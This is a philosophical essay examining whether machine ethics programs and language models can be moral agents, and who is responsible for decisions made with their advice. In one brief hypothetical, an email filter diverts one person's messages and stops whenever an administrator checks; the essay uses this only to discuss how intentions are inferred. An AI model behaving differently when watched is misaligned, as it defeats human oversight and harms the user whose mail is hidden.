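Their example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie designed around 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves, and the operator draws one at random. Menace eventually stops losing because the operator adjusts the beads after each game. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move Menace made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them.

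Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond and make moves that nobody dictates, but cannot see it learn. Over a whole tournament, an observer sees its play improve, and at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They use a threshold to judge which kind an agent is. Let *x* stand for the values of the observable facts, *f* for a function that turns them into a single number, and *t* for a tolerance people have agreed on. The agent is good if *f*(*x*) never exceeds *t*, and evil otherwise. For an email filter, *f* might be the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong folder. If the tolerance is 1%, a filter that misfiles twelve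 messages in a thousand is evil.

Floridi and Sanders's main example involves two hospital carers, H and W. Each monitors a patient, makes flexible decisions using old and new information, and revises its procedures based on past successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but an observer who knows only these facts cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both carers are moral agents.

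Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to scold a piece of software, so they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something good or bad if it is the source of it. It is responsible only if it also had the right state of mind. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was accountable for the evil but not responsible for it. A rescue dog that finds a missing walker is likewise the source of something good, though for the dog it is a game. When a machine causes harm, people can modify it, isolate it or delete it, much as they censure, imprison or execute human offenders.

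This view is most attractive when harm has many small causes. A computer that monitors a patient might restart during an operation because its software conflicts with another program. Dozens of programmers, testers and managers may each have contributed a little. Floridi and Sanders think that the search for a guilty individual can be endless in such cases, and that it is better to find and correct the source of the harm.

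MedEthEx probably does not qualify as a moral agent even on this generous account. It can revise its rule in response to what people enter, but it does nothing without that input, so it lacks the kind of autonomy the account requires. A language model that works through a long task on its own is a much better candidate.

### Wallace's objections

Wallace accepts that machines behave in goal-directed ways but denies that they have goals. Unlike a person, who can adopt, reconsider and give up a goal, a machine pursues its developer's goals and cannot alter, negotiate or refuse them, so it is merely the developer's agent. Floridi and Sanders had briefly addressed goals, writing that an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of facts and that both H and W would display it. This doesn't answer Wallace's objection that a machine cannot revise its goals.

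The objection works against MedEthEx, which cannot decide that it cares more about saving lives than about respecting refusals. But people do not invent their goals from nothing either. A nurse acquires hers from parents, teachers and a profession, and nobody thinks this makes her merely their delegate. Her goals are presumably her own because she can examine them and change them for a reason. That ability comes in degrees, and a machine might have some of it. Chatbots already refuse some requests. Wallace could reply that their developers trained them to refuse, but would then have to explain why training undermines a machine's ownership of its goals when upbringing does not undermine a person's.

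The email filter raises the question of intention. Wallace says it is crucial to know whether a message about someone's health or parole application ended up in the spam by accident. An accident calls for repair or retraining, whereas deliberately diverting the message may be a crime. Floridi and Sanders can accept nearly all of this, since they agree that intentions affect blame. They only deny that we have to know something's intentions before calling it a moral agent, and they point out that nobody can observe another agent's intentions directly.

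Wallace answers that people infer intentions from behaviour. This is true, but it could undermine Wallace's case. If a filter diverted only one person's messages and stopped whenever an administrator was checking, the same reasoning would lead one to infer that the filter did this intentionally. To avoid that conclusion, Wallace has to appeal to something behind the behaviour, such as a conscious mind or the instructions of the person who wrote the filter.

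Wallace argues that the H and W story assumes what it should prove, because it stipulates that both carers can go beyond their instructions. A machine that can do that already resembles a person in the disputed respect. If the machine can't, then someone outside the story made the decision, perhaps the developer or the hospital manager. Wallace compares the machine with a social worker sent out after hours to take a newborn baby from its mother. The social worker is also carrying out someone else's decision, but she can explain her part in it and take responsibility for it. Wallace also changes the story so that both carers switch off a patient's life support and the human one stands to gain money from the death. Floridi and Sanders would have to call the two equally accountable, which leaves out the human's financial motive, the fact the police would consider most important.

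Most of this criticism is fair. The observer cannot tell H from W because none of the chosen facts distinguishes them, just as two cars look alike to someone who records only their colour. Still, the story is a useful challenge, because anyone who thinks something is missing has to say what it is and why it matters. Wallace answers that a moral agent has its own reasons and can explain them. In 2013 a short conversation would have exposed the machine. A chatbot can now give a fluent account of its reasons, so Wallace's answer depends on whether those reasons are really its own.

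*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses levels of abstraction to argue against the theory that introduced them. A user sees only how a program behaves, but its designer also sees the table of rules that controls it. If the program cannot modify that table, then at the designer's level it differs from a human being and is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility. Menace lost its status as an agent in the same way when somebody looked inside the boxes. The designer's level also seems right for an inquiry into a patient's death, since the investigators would want to know how the program worked. However, the more detailed description cannot always be decisive, because a complete account of a person's brain might also reveal a fixed procedure, and few people would conclude from this that there are no moral agents.

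Wallace's last objection is that re-engineering a machine so that it cannot cause the same harm again corrects a malfunction but does not hold anyone to account. A person who has been harmed can expect an acknowledgement, an honest explanation, and action to prevent a repetition, and re-engineering provides only the last. It also removes the machine's ability to repeat the act, whereas a person who has served a sentence can still offend again. Doing the same to a person, as the authorities do in *A Clockwork Orange*, would destroy the moral agency that made the person accountable.

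This is the most persuasive of the four objections, and Floridi and Sanders partly concede it. They say that re-engineering a machine doesn't punish it, just as building higher banks doesn't punish a river for flooding. But then their "accountability" means little more than being a source of good or harm, and a hospital that promises a family it will hold somebody accountable is promising more than that.

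*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* argues that theories of this kind give agency and responsibility a new and more limited meaning without explaining why anyone should adopt it. Floridi and Sanders do have a reason, which is that it is difficult to find a culprit when many people have contributed to a harm. Brey (2014) suggests another way to deal with this difficulty, which is to call artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications. The monitor that restarts during surgery is a moral factor. Engineers can repair it without calling it an agent, and the hospital can still ask who should have tested it.

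### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Even if the standard account is right, a machine might satisfy it. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that an entity could have all the usual capacities of a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience, such as the way pain hurts. Semler accepts that moral agents need access consciousness, which is the availability of information to memory, reasoning and other mental processes, but a machine could have that without feeling anything.

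The argument considers four capacities. The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country takes her passport when she travels to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. She may also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling.

Moral concepts look harder to separate from experience, because anyone who has never felt pain seems to be missing something. Semler agrees, but denies that the missing part is necessary. An entity could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behaviour, and then work out what it ought to do. People often think about other people's pain in this way.

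A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short route, and act accordingly. His decision would also have to change if the facts were different. In Semler's view, none of these steps requires a feeling. Finally, moral understanding involves reasoning abilities such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining this in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case.

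Carissa Véliz disagrees, arguing in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are not moral agents. According to Semler, Véliz thinks that an agent has to "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people make many moral decisions without much feeling, and that feelings such as fear and self-interest often lead them astray. Véliz also considers the functionalist claim that to be a moral agent is to act like one. One of her answers is that engineers may never build an algorithm that fully matches a human moral agent. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that an algorithm that did match one would not be a moral agent.

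*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues from virtue ethics that a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons and perceives those reasons in experience, whereas a machine only infers patterns of behaviour. If so, a machine cannot be virtuous. But most people are not especially virtuous either, and they are still accountable. Semler similarly suggests that psychopaths, who understand other people's feelings without sharing them, may simply be bad moral agents.

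Semler makes a good case that an unconscious machine could have moral obligations and act on them. Himma's argument about praise and punishment is harder to answer. Semler grants that praising an unfeeling robot to make it happy would be pointless, but thinks the robot could still deserve the praise. This is plausible for praise but much less so for punishment. Himma holds, in a passage Wallace quotes, that a bad act upsets a balance of justice which only censure or punishment can restore. It is hard to see how penalizing a machine could restore that balance if the machine loses nothing it cares about. A dead patient's family may also want whoever was at fault to feel remorse, which an unconscious machine could only claim to feel.

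### Are the weaker agents agents at all?

Moor counts even a watch as an "ethical-impact agent". Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, thinks this stretches the word "agent" too far. Moor had considered and rejected two arguments for drawing a sharp line between full ethical agents, such as adult humans, and everything below them. The first is that only full ethical agents are agents at all, and the second is that no machine could have the features a full ethical agent needs. Wandmacher defends the first argument but agrees with Moor in rejecting the second. On this view, there could be moral machines, but they would have to be full moral agents. A machine that only models moral behaviour, or that people use in morally charged situations, is not an agent of any kind.

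MedEthEx would therefore not be an agent, and "explicit ethical agent" would be a misnomer. Wallace disagrees, describing these programs as agents but not moral agents. The dispute depends on what agency requires. Semler notes that on some minimal views, bacteria and simple learning programs are agents because they behave in goal-directed ways. Moral agency also requires the ability to act for reasons. Wandmacher is right about MedEthEx by that standard, because the program calculates but does not act for reasons of its own. Wallace could concede this without weakening the case for using the program, which does not depend on its being an agent. Calling it an agent may still do some harm if the word leads a nurse to treat the program's output as a colleague's opinion.

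Whether to build artificial moral agents is a separate question. Researchers use the term loosely, often for any machine with some capacity for moral reasoning. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) criticise the usual reasons for building them. Supporters say that such machines are inevitable, and that they would prevent harm, win public trust, be harder to use immorally, reason about morality better than people do, and help people understand human morality.

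Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim of inevitability by distinguishing between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that advises emergency call handlers on the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. A life may depend on its advice, but a human makes the final decision. A therapy dog also contributes to a patient's care without any capacity for moral reasoning.

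In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers and commentators reply to the critics, but they disagree with one another nearly as much as with the critics. They all agree only that the research is worth doing. Adam Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values within limits fixed in advance, but would not give a surgical robot that freedom. Ben Byford points out that a driverless car may have to act before a human can react. Alan Winfield builds ethical robots to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, but is sceptical about using them in the real world.

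The Andersons, who developed MedEthEx, think that machines will inevitably work on their own in ways that matter ethically, and that those machines will need ethical principles. They would keep people in charge of decisions where the ethics is in dispute. They say that their machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, and they welcome this. They do not want a machine to be able to act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built it to take the blame for any unethical behaviour. They agree with Wallace on this point.

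The criticism weakens the case for independent robots more than the case for advisory programs, because a nurse who consults MedEthEx still makes the decision. But unlike Corti, which estimates a medical risk, MedEthEx answers the moral question itself, so a nurse who followed its advice without thinking would in effect give it a moral role.

### Do today's systems change the argument?

Wallace imagines an offender who wants to dispute a machine's assessment that he is too dangerous for parole. The machine can say only that his record puts him above a threshold. It cannot weigh his claim that he has worked on controlling his impulses. Wallace notes that even this much conversation was beyond the machines of 2013. A language model can now discuss the offender's record with him, consider his argument and change its recommendation. It can also explain how it went wrong and apologise.

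The same is true of Wallace's claim that an artificial carer could only repeat that it had instructions to act in a certain way. Wallace also assumed that a machine's sponsors set its threshold, but nobody chose METHAD's weights by hand. Because of these changes, anyone who denies that such systems are moral agents can no longer argue that the machine is unable to take part in the conversation, although the changes do not show that a machine holds the beliefs it states.

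Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, still deny that present AI systems are moral agents. They define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and whom others can hold accountable, and they say that these systems lack sentience and any human sense of responsibility when harm occurs. They also object to Floridi and Sanders's separation of accountability from responsibility, which they think risks making accountability disappear. They would rather treat AI as a resource that helps nurses with difficult decisions, and they point out that nurses often have to judge when to depart from a protocol.

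Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, offer a more detailed argument about doctors. They say that a clinician bears three kinds of responsibility, and that AI can bear none of them:

- epistemic responsibility, for how one applies knowledge to a particular patient
- relational responsibility, for responding to the patient as someone who is suffering
- phronetic responsibility, for the practical wisdom to decide what should be done for that patient

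In their view, a language model only mimics rational thought, and more data would not help because clinical judgement depends more on context than on statistics. This argument was stronger when an ethical adviser received three scores for each option. A chatbot can take in several pages about the patient's family, beliefs and fears, and researchers can test how well it uses this information.

The argument about relationships does not depend on performance in the same way. Some philosophers hold that a machine's moral status should depend on how people relate to it, not on inner properties such as free will. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that the relationship that matters in medicine is the face-to-face encounter, which AI cannot enter because it cannot perceive suffering as a call for help. If "perceive" means only recognising that a patient is in distress and needs help, a machine may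 well be able to do it. If it means being moved by the distress, the argument again relies on Himma's requirement of consciousness, and Semler's reply applies.

### Which conclusions depend on consciousness?

MedEthEx and METHAD are not moral agents, whether or not moral agency requires consciousness. They have no beliefs about people, cannot question the duties they apply, and rely on someone else to identify the relevant facts. They fail the conditions for moral agency set by Gert, Semler and Himma.

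One can also argue, without appealing to consciousness, that present language models are not moral agents. An agent that responds to moral reasons should change its decision when the reasons change, but not when only the wording changes. In tests on clinical cases, language models sometimes did not meet this standard. Gemini, for example, reversed its advice about a child's broken elbow after researchers rephrased the question. But people are inconsistent too, and these tests, which used models from 2024, cannot rule out a more consistent model.

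Wallace's broader claim, that no increase in intelligence or independence could make a machine a moral agent, does need the premise. Without it, a machine with all four capacities that Semler describes would qualify. The claim that a machine could never properly apologise to someone it had harmed also needs the premise. An unconscious machine could admit the harm, explain it truthfully and change its behaviour, and would lack only the regret.

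The people who build a machine and choose to use it remain answerable for what they did, whether or not the machine is conscious. Wallace points out that even if a machine were culpable, its developers and sponsors might be too. Similarly, a hospital that employs a careless nurse is still to blame even though the nurse is a moral agent.

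## If it is not a moral agent, what is it good for?

Wallace holds that a program can do useful moral work without being a moral agent. The thesis does not set the argument out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Practitioners have to make difficult moral decisions, and they sometimes make them badly.
2. A program that holds moral categories can carry out calculations that bear on these decisions.
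3. Those calculations can help a practitioner to decide better.
4. The program needs neither moral agency nor much autonomy to carry them out.
5. Such a program can therefore be valuable as an adviser although it is not a moral agent.
6. Only a moral agent can make a moral judgement and answer for it.
7. The judgement should therefore stay with the practitioner.

Someone who thinks machines could be moral agents may reject the last two steps and still accept the first five. The third step most needs evidence. Wallace supports it with MedEthEx, whose designers reported no trial with nurses or patients.

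*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. The surgeon had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive the kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Ethics committees have more time, but their members rarely manage to study all the information, and they may listen to some colleagues more than others.

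Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace such mistakes to ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, strong emotion and bias. People readily cite these faults when they criticise someone else's moral judgement, so a program that helped the surgeon avoid them would be applying standards he already accepts. This makes the third step more plausible, because the program could help without having the right moral theory.

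### Three kinds of help

Wallace wants such a program to pick out matters that need moral attention, present alternative lines of reasoning, and reveal the unstated criteria behind past decisions. Wallace illustrates the second of these with the expectant mother who harmed an earlier child and has since worked on her anger and her parenting. Her case can also illustrate the other two.

Suppose a risk tool rates the danger to the unborn baby as high because of the earlier harm. A program that picked out moral matters might flag that the file mentions a completed anger-management course but contains nothing about how removal would affect the baby. It would then prompt the social worker to consider both points, without needing to evaluate either itself.

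If it also presented alternatives, it would give the reasoning for each one and the facts that reasoning depends on. The case for removal is that a newborn cannot protect himself and a mistake could kill him, but this case is weaker if someone can visit the home every day. The case for supporting the mother at home is that she has changed and that separating her from the baby could do lasting damage to their bond. This case is weaker if the only evidence of change is a course certificate. The social worker would still have to choose, but would know what to find out first.

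To reveal hidden criteria, the program would need a record of earlier decisions. Imagine that a department has dealt with four similar families, in all of which the mother had harmed an earlier child:

| Family | Mother had changed | Grandparent in the home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Baby removed |
| B | No | No | Baby removed |
| C | Yes | Yes | Baby stayed |
| D | No | Yes | Baby stayed |

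In these four cases, the decision always matched whether a grandparent lived in the home. Whether the mother had changed made no difference, though the staff may believe they give credit for it. Having a grandparent in the home may be a good criterion, since a grandparent can watch over the baby. But a mother whose own parents are dead would lose her child whatever she did, and the staff might not want to defend that once they saw it. The program could find the pattern only if somebody had recorded who lived in each home. It also couldn't tell whether the decisions depended on the grandparent or on something that tends to go with one, such as a larger house.

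Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a systematic way to find such criteria, using kidney transplants as a test case. They ask people which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They then present pairs of patients in which these features conflict, and let people choose a patient or flip a coin. A coin flip suggests that the person sees no important difference between the two. A program can learn a model of each person's judgements from enough of these choices, and the model may differ from what that person says matters.

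In the early surveys, nearly all respondents thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority thought that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. They disagreed about whether a patient's criminal record and number of dependants should count. Leaving race out of the model would not be enough to remove its influence, because a postal code can act as a proxy for race.

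The surgeon could eventually consult a model trained on his judgements in hundreds of such conflicts and corrected for ignorance, confusion and bias. If it agreed with his choice, he could be more confident, and if it disagreed, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there was time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had begun to collect the choices but had not tested all the corrections, which are the hardest part of the plan.

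### How much of this does MedEthEx do?

Wallace credits MedEthEx with identifying a moral matter because it raises non-treatment as an option alongside treatment. But a nurse opens MedEthEx because a patient has refused treatment, so she has already noticed the dilemma. The program instead helps by asking her questions about the refusal, which may bring up something she had overlooked. To alert her to a dilemma she had missed, it would have to run in the background, as prescription checks do, and find the doubtful refusal in the patient's notes.

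If its rule selects one action, MedEthEx reports that action as the correct one. It does not present alternative lines of reasoning. Truth-Teller, which gives arguments in both directions, comes much closer to what Wallace describes.

The program is best at revealing hidden criteria, because it produced an explicit rule from verdicts that ethicists had reached without one. Wallace writes that MedEthEx also amends its rule based on clinicians' answers to its questions. Wallace cites Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* for this, but the sentence quoted from that book mentions only a model of expert judgement learned from similar cases. According to Anderson and colleagues, an ethicist enters the cases in a separate training module. The program could not learn the rule from the nurse's answers anyway, because they describe the patient and do not include a verdict on what the nurse should have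 done.

MedEthEx therefore reveals the criteria of the ethicists who trained it, whereas Wallace hoped that such a program would reveal those of practitioners. A hospital ward could come closer to Wallace's aim by training the program on the ward's own past decisions, including the verdicts. The resulting rule would usefully describe how the ward behaves, but it would be a poor source of advice because its recommendations would include the ward's bad habits.

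### Is there a duty to use such a program?

Wallace argues that practitioners have a prima facie moral obligation to use proven decision-making technologies, because professionals commit to their clients and to the community that they will do the best they can. If a tool leads to even moderately better assessments, that commitment requires them to use it, though they may have to change the way they work. The claim covers structured tools of every kind, and Wallace does not work out what it would mean for ethical advisers in particular.

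Practitioners have no obligation to use a tool that is unsafe or unready, or for which they have had too little training, though they should formally raise the problem. Where professionals reasonably disagree about the best method, each may use the one they prefer while keeping up with the evidence. Employers also have a duty not to impose a tool before someone has confirmed that it works.

Wallace considers this a strict obligation despite its many conditions, although other considerations can defeat it. The obligation's main effect is to rule out personal taste as a reason for ignoring a tool that would help clients.

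A more practical objection is that experts can manage without such tools. Wallace answers with CareTrack, an Australian study of medical care published in 2012. Clinicians used the recommended risk-assessment tools for diabetes, stroke and pneumonia in less than 2% of appropriate cases, and followed the recommended treatment for high blood pressure in slightly less than half. Care to prevent blood clots was more likely to be appropriate when the tools were part of the normal routine. So experienced people often leave out recommended steps unless something prompts them, and a reminder to ask why a patient is refusing might be useful for the same reason. The study also supported the complaint that clinicians have too many tools and guidelines, some of them badly out of date.

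Wallace allows practitioners to depart from a tool's intended use but distinguishes a workaround from misuse. Staff in New South Wales emergency departments used a workaround when they shared a login to save time, which made the records less accurate but let the work go on. Some child protection workers misused Structured Decision Making by adjusting their answers until it produced the assessment they had already reached, and then presenting the result as the tool's. Wallace thinks they should have argued openly for overriding it. A nurse could misuse MedEthEx in the same way by changing a single answer about the patient's state of mind.

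### What would count as proof?

Since no later event shows whether ethical advice was right, "proven" cannot mean here what it means for a tool that predicts strokes.

We might judge a program by how well it agrees with experts, which is how the designers of GenEth and METHAD tested theirs. But experts may be wrong, and Anderson and colleagues point out that their system can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree about particular dilemmas. A program's worth would therefore be easiest to prove in cases where experts agree, which are the cases where practitioners least need its help.

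Because people often disagree about ethics, Moor prefers to test the machine by asking it to justify its decisions. Justifications at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would be evidence that it is competent at that kind of decision. When Moor proposed this test in 2009, few programs could have attempted it. A chatbot can now produce a persuasive justification for almost any recommendation, including a bad one, so the test is much less informative than it was.

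A hospital could more easily test whether the program improves the way people decide. It could give a flagging program to half its wards and compare how often nurses in each group discover that a patient has misunderstood the treatment. It could also check whether staff still stand by their decisions a week later, after they have slept and read the whole file. Neither measure requires anyone to know the right answer to the dilemma. A program could therefore meet Wallace's condition by raising questions, long before anyone could show that its verdicts were correct.

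When employers do not wait for proof, the tools they adopt can do harm, as the Structured Decision Making tools did in child protection. These tools had no fully independent research behind them, and Wallace noted in 2013 that Queensland had introduced them with very little opportunity for practitioners to discuss their merits. According to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Safeguarding the rights of Aboriginal children in the child protection system* (2024), New South Wales bought its version in 2011, and the provider strongly recommended a review every two to five years. External reviews in 2017 and 2019 warned that the tools were open to caseworkers' bias about Aboriginal families. The government agreed to an independent review, but nobody had carried one out by June 2024. By then the department knew that the tools were causing a disproportionate number of Aboriginal children to be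 taken into care unnecessarily, but it had not counted how many.

Both states have since given up part of the system. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Changes to assessing risk in child protection* (2024) announced that an assessment with 13 questions and no scores would replace the risk tool from September that year, leaving the conclusion to professional judgement. Queensland Child Safety (2022) had already deleted the page on family risk evaluation from its practice manual. Branco, in *Queensland Child Safety Department Ditches 'Racially Biased' Screening Tool*, reported that the state acted after preliminary findings on the tool's accuracy for Indigenous and non-Indigenous children. Some of the other tools remain in Queensland, where Child Safety's *Structured decision making* (2025) still covers assessments of safety and of the strengths and needs of parents and children.

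None of this refutes Wallace, whose conditions these tools had not met. But it shows that a tool should count as "proven" only if someone independent has shown that it works for each group of people affected and with the staff who will use it. The last condition matters for MedEthEx because, if nurses are quicker to doubt the refusals of patients who speak little English, the program will advise pressing those patients more often, even though language is not part of its rule.

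A sound assessment helps nobody unless someone acts on it. The NSW Ombudsman's *No capacity to allocate* (2026) shows that in 2023–24 local offices closed 193 cases because of competing priorities, although investigators had substantiated the reports and the last risk rating was high or very high. Advice to support a mother at home would be equally useless if the office had nobody to send.

### If the program is fairer, why only advise?

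Moor gives an example that counts against the last step of Wallace's argument. After Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans in 2005, the relief effort was, in his words, "dangerously incompetent". A future machine might be more competent and less biased than officials at tracking needs and supplies and deciding whom to help first.

Moor separates the question of whether a machine is competent to decide from the question of whether people should let it. Someone could reasonably prefer to choose her own next meal even if a machine were perfectly competent to choose it for her. But disaster victims do not choose how officials distribute aid in any case, and a victim whom a biased official would pass over has good reason to prefer the machine.

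Wallace repeats the example and adds that the program could allocate aid by need regardless of race or culture, but that its decisions would still be advisory. The passage gives no reason for this. If officials are free to overrule a fairer program, they can reintroduce their bias each time they do. The decisions might also be advisory in name only. If 20,000 requests arrive in a day and ten officials work twelve-hour shifts, each request gets about 22 seconds, which is enough time to click "approve" but not to make a moral judgement.

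What Wallace writes elsewhere about child protection can help defend the restriction. A program cannot judge whether its rules suit an unusual situation, such as the aftermath of a disaster. Child abuse rose in North Carolina after Hurricane Floyd, for instance, probably because parents were under more stress and had less support. A risk tool designed for normal times would not have allowed for that.

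Wallace also considers the suggestion that a program merely acts as the delegate of the experts who designed it, and replies with an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, the automatic door closer. It is more reliable than a human porter, but it shuts out children and disabled people who cannot push hard enough, without detecting that it has done so. A relief program that took requests only by phone would fail people without a working phone in much the same way.

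These are good reasons to have people monitor the program and to let them send help it has not recommended, but they do not show that a person must approve every food parcel. Wallace similarly accepts that patients may receive routine test results, and welfare claimants the results of income assessments, without a practitioner's involvement. Wallace does not accept this for decisions that fundamentally affect someone's wellbeing, such as refusing an organ transplant.

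The same division between acting and advising would suit disaster relief. A program could distribute water and blankets by itself, under criteria that people had set and could revise. A doctor would decide which patients leave a flooded hospital first, with the program's ranking as advice. Whether a program should only advise therefore depends on the stakes, the number of decisions and the quality of the people available, as well as on its lack of moral agency. For the newborn baby, the stakes and the number of decisions favour leaving the decision to a person, but the quality of the people available varies from office to office.

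Anderson and colleagues started with advisers for practical reasons and planned to move on to machines that follow ethical principles themselves. Wallace, by contrast, wants practitioners to keep making the moral decisions, however capable the machines become.

### Can a program advise without understanding?

MedEthEx represents a dying man's refusal as the numbers −2, −2 and +2. It does not understand what death is or why anyone would mind being overruled. One might object that its output is not moral advice, because an adviser must understand the reasons for a recommendation and believe that it is right.

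A tool can help people who understand a subject without understanding anything itself, as a textbook of medical ethics or a checklist on the wall of an operating theatre does. Moor says that a chess program plays well without being conscious, because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he thinks the same could be true of ethics. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg likewise say that their program need not understand the judgements it predicts, and compare it to the satellite navigation that drivers follow even against their instincts.

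These comparisons only partly work. A driver finds out whether she has arrived, and a chess player finds out who won, so both can learn how far to trust the machine. A nurse gets no such confirmation. A textbook has an author who understood what he was writing, so its reader is in effect taking that author's advice. The same is roughly true of MedEthEx, because an ethicist could check everything its rule recommends. It is less true of METHAD, and a chatbot may produce advice that no person has considered.

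The objection also matters less for some kinds of help than for others. "Have you asked whether she is afraid of the operation?" is a good question whether it comes from a colleague, a poster or a program, because the nurse can see why it matters and go and ask. But if the nurse is given only a recommendation to try again and can't reconstruct the reasons for it, she has to take it on trust, and then it matters a great deal whether anyone or anything behind it understood her patient. Wallace's three capabilities mostly provide the safer kind of help, although the program Wallace chose to illustrate them gives verdicts.

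Fossa (2018), in *Artificial moral agents*, asks whether such machines are "moral mentors or sensible tools". What Fossa calls the Continuity Approach holds that artificial and human moral agents do not differ significantly in kind, which Fossa considers a necessary assumption of machine ethics. The Discontinuity Approach holds that they differ essentially, and Fossa thinks it gives a clearer account of what these machines are. In a later reply collected by Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa writes that the machines' morality "lies entirely in our eyes and hands", and describes them as tools that work without constant supervision, under constraints that matter morally to the people who design and use them.

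Wallace's advisers are tools in this sense, with less independence than most of the tools Fossa has in mind. But people can easily mistake a tool that gives opinions for a mentor, and the difference affects what a nurse should do when she disagrees with its advice. If a respected senior colleague told her to try again, she might reasonably defer to their experience. If MedEthEx gives the same advice, she should check which answer produced it and whether her patient resembles any of the four patients in the training cases.

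## Who answers for a decision made with such advice?

A parole board refuses to release a man because a risk tool puts him above its threshold. He has worked hard to control his impulses, and he wants to know who decided that he should stay in prison. Wallace, who uses this example, holds that the tool decided nothing, since it only compared the man's record with a number. The moral decisions were to set the threshold where it is and to refuse parole to people above it. Wallace attributes both to the tool's sponsors, the organisations that adopted it, who also decided how much each fact about an offender would count.

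Choosing a risk threshold requires a value judgement. Suppose the tool's estimates are accurate and the board refuses to release anyone with a 30% risk of violent reoffending. Of every 100 men with exactly that score, 30 would reoffend violently if released and 70 would not. By refusing them all, the board keeps more than two harmless men in prison for each dangerous one. That may be the right policy, but someone has to defend it on grounds other than the statistics.

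Other people's choices also shape the advice. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, counts trouble at school as a risk factor, so a man of forty may stay in prison partly because of what he did at twelve.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What the offender could fairly ask |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts count | Developers | Why does my schooling still matter? |
| How much each fact counts | Developers and sponsors | Why can't recent effort outweigh an old offence? |
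| Where the threshold lies | Sponsors | How many harmless people will you hold to stop one dangerous one? |
| What goes on the form | The assessor | Is my record accurate? |
| Whether to follow the result | The parole board | Did you consider how I have changed? |

When a program learns its weights from examples, as METHAD does, nobody can explain why a particular weight is 0.4 and not 0.3. But METHAD's developers can answer for choosing the 69 cases, supplying answers where the books gave none, and deciding that an output of 0.5 or more would mean "treat".

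### What a harmed person can expect

Suppose a nurse records a patient's refusal of treatment as fully autonomous. MedEthEx advises the nurse to accept the refusal, she does, and the patient dies. The patient's husband later learns that his wife's medication had left her confused. On Wallace's account, the nurse and the hospital owe him an acknowledgement in proportion to the harm, an honest explanation, and action to prevent it from happening again.

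An acknowledgement has to come from someone who could have chosen differently and can admit that they should have. A chatbot could write the husband a moving letter, but it could not make that admission on the nurse's behalf. Wallace adds that an acknowledgement often requires personal contact.

The program can help more with explaining the decision. Its log would show that the nurse answered "yes" to the question of whether the refusal was fully autonomous, and which clause of the rule then applied. That record may be more reliable than anyone's memory, but it would not show why she answered "yes". Perhaps she had only four minutes because two colleagues were off sick, and only she and her manager can explain that. Wallace points out that such reasons also alert other practitioners to problems they might otherwise miss.

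To prevent a repetition, the developers could add a question about medication, but somebody has to notice that it is missing, decide to add it, and make sure the ward uses the new version. The husband can get part of the explanation from a program, which people can then repair, but he needs people for the rest.

### When many people each contribute a little

The husband may find that everyone behaved more or less reasonably. The developers consulted ethicists, the hospital relied on the developers, the manager arranged some training, and the nurse did her best in the time she had. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Floridi and Sanders would treat the program as accountable and correct it. Wallace thinks people must still try to identify those responsible, even if they cannot find everyone or work out each person's share, partly because the attempt shows people who do this kind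 of work that they will have to answer for it.

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) consider a "digital tumour board", a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions to score treatments for breast cancer. If its advice harms a patient, responsibility might lie with the doctor, the hospital, the software company or the developers. Bleher and Braun call this a diffusion of responsibility and distinguish it from a gap, in which nobody is responsible. They argue that a gap results from managing the diffusion badly, much as bystanders at an accident may each assume that someone else will help.

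In their most difficult case, the software works as designed and the doctors interpret its output sensibly, but bias in the historical data leads to worse treatment for some patients. An ethical adviser could have the same fault. If the ethicists who judged its training cases underrated life with a disability, the program would repeat their mistake without any malfunction.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that such cases leave a gap and finds an abundance of responsible people instead. On this account, a person must answer for a harm if

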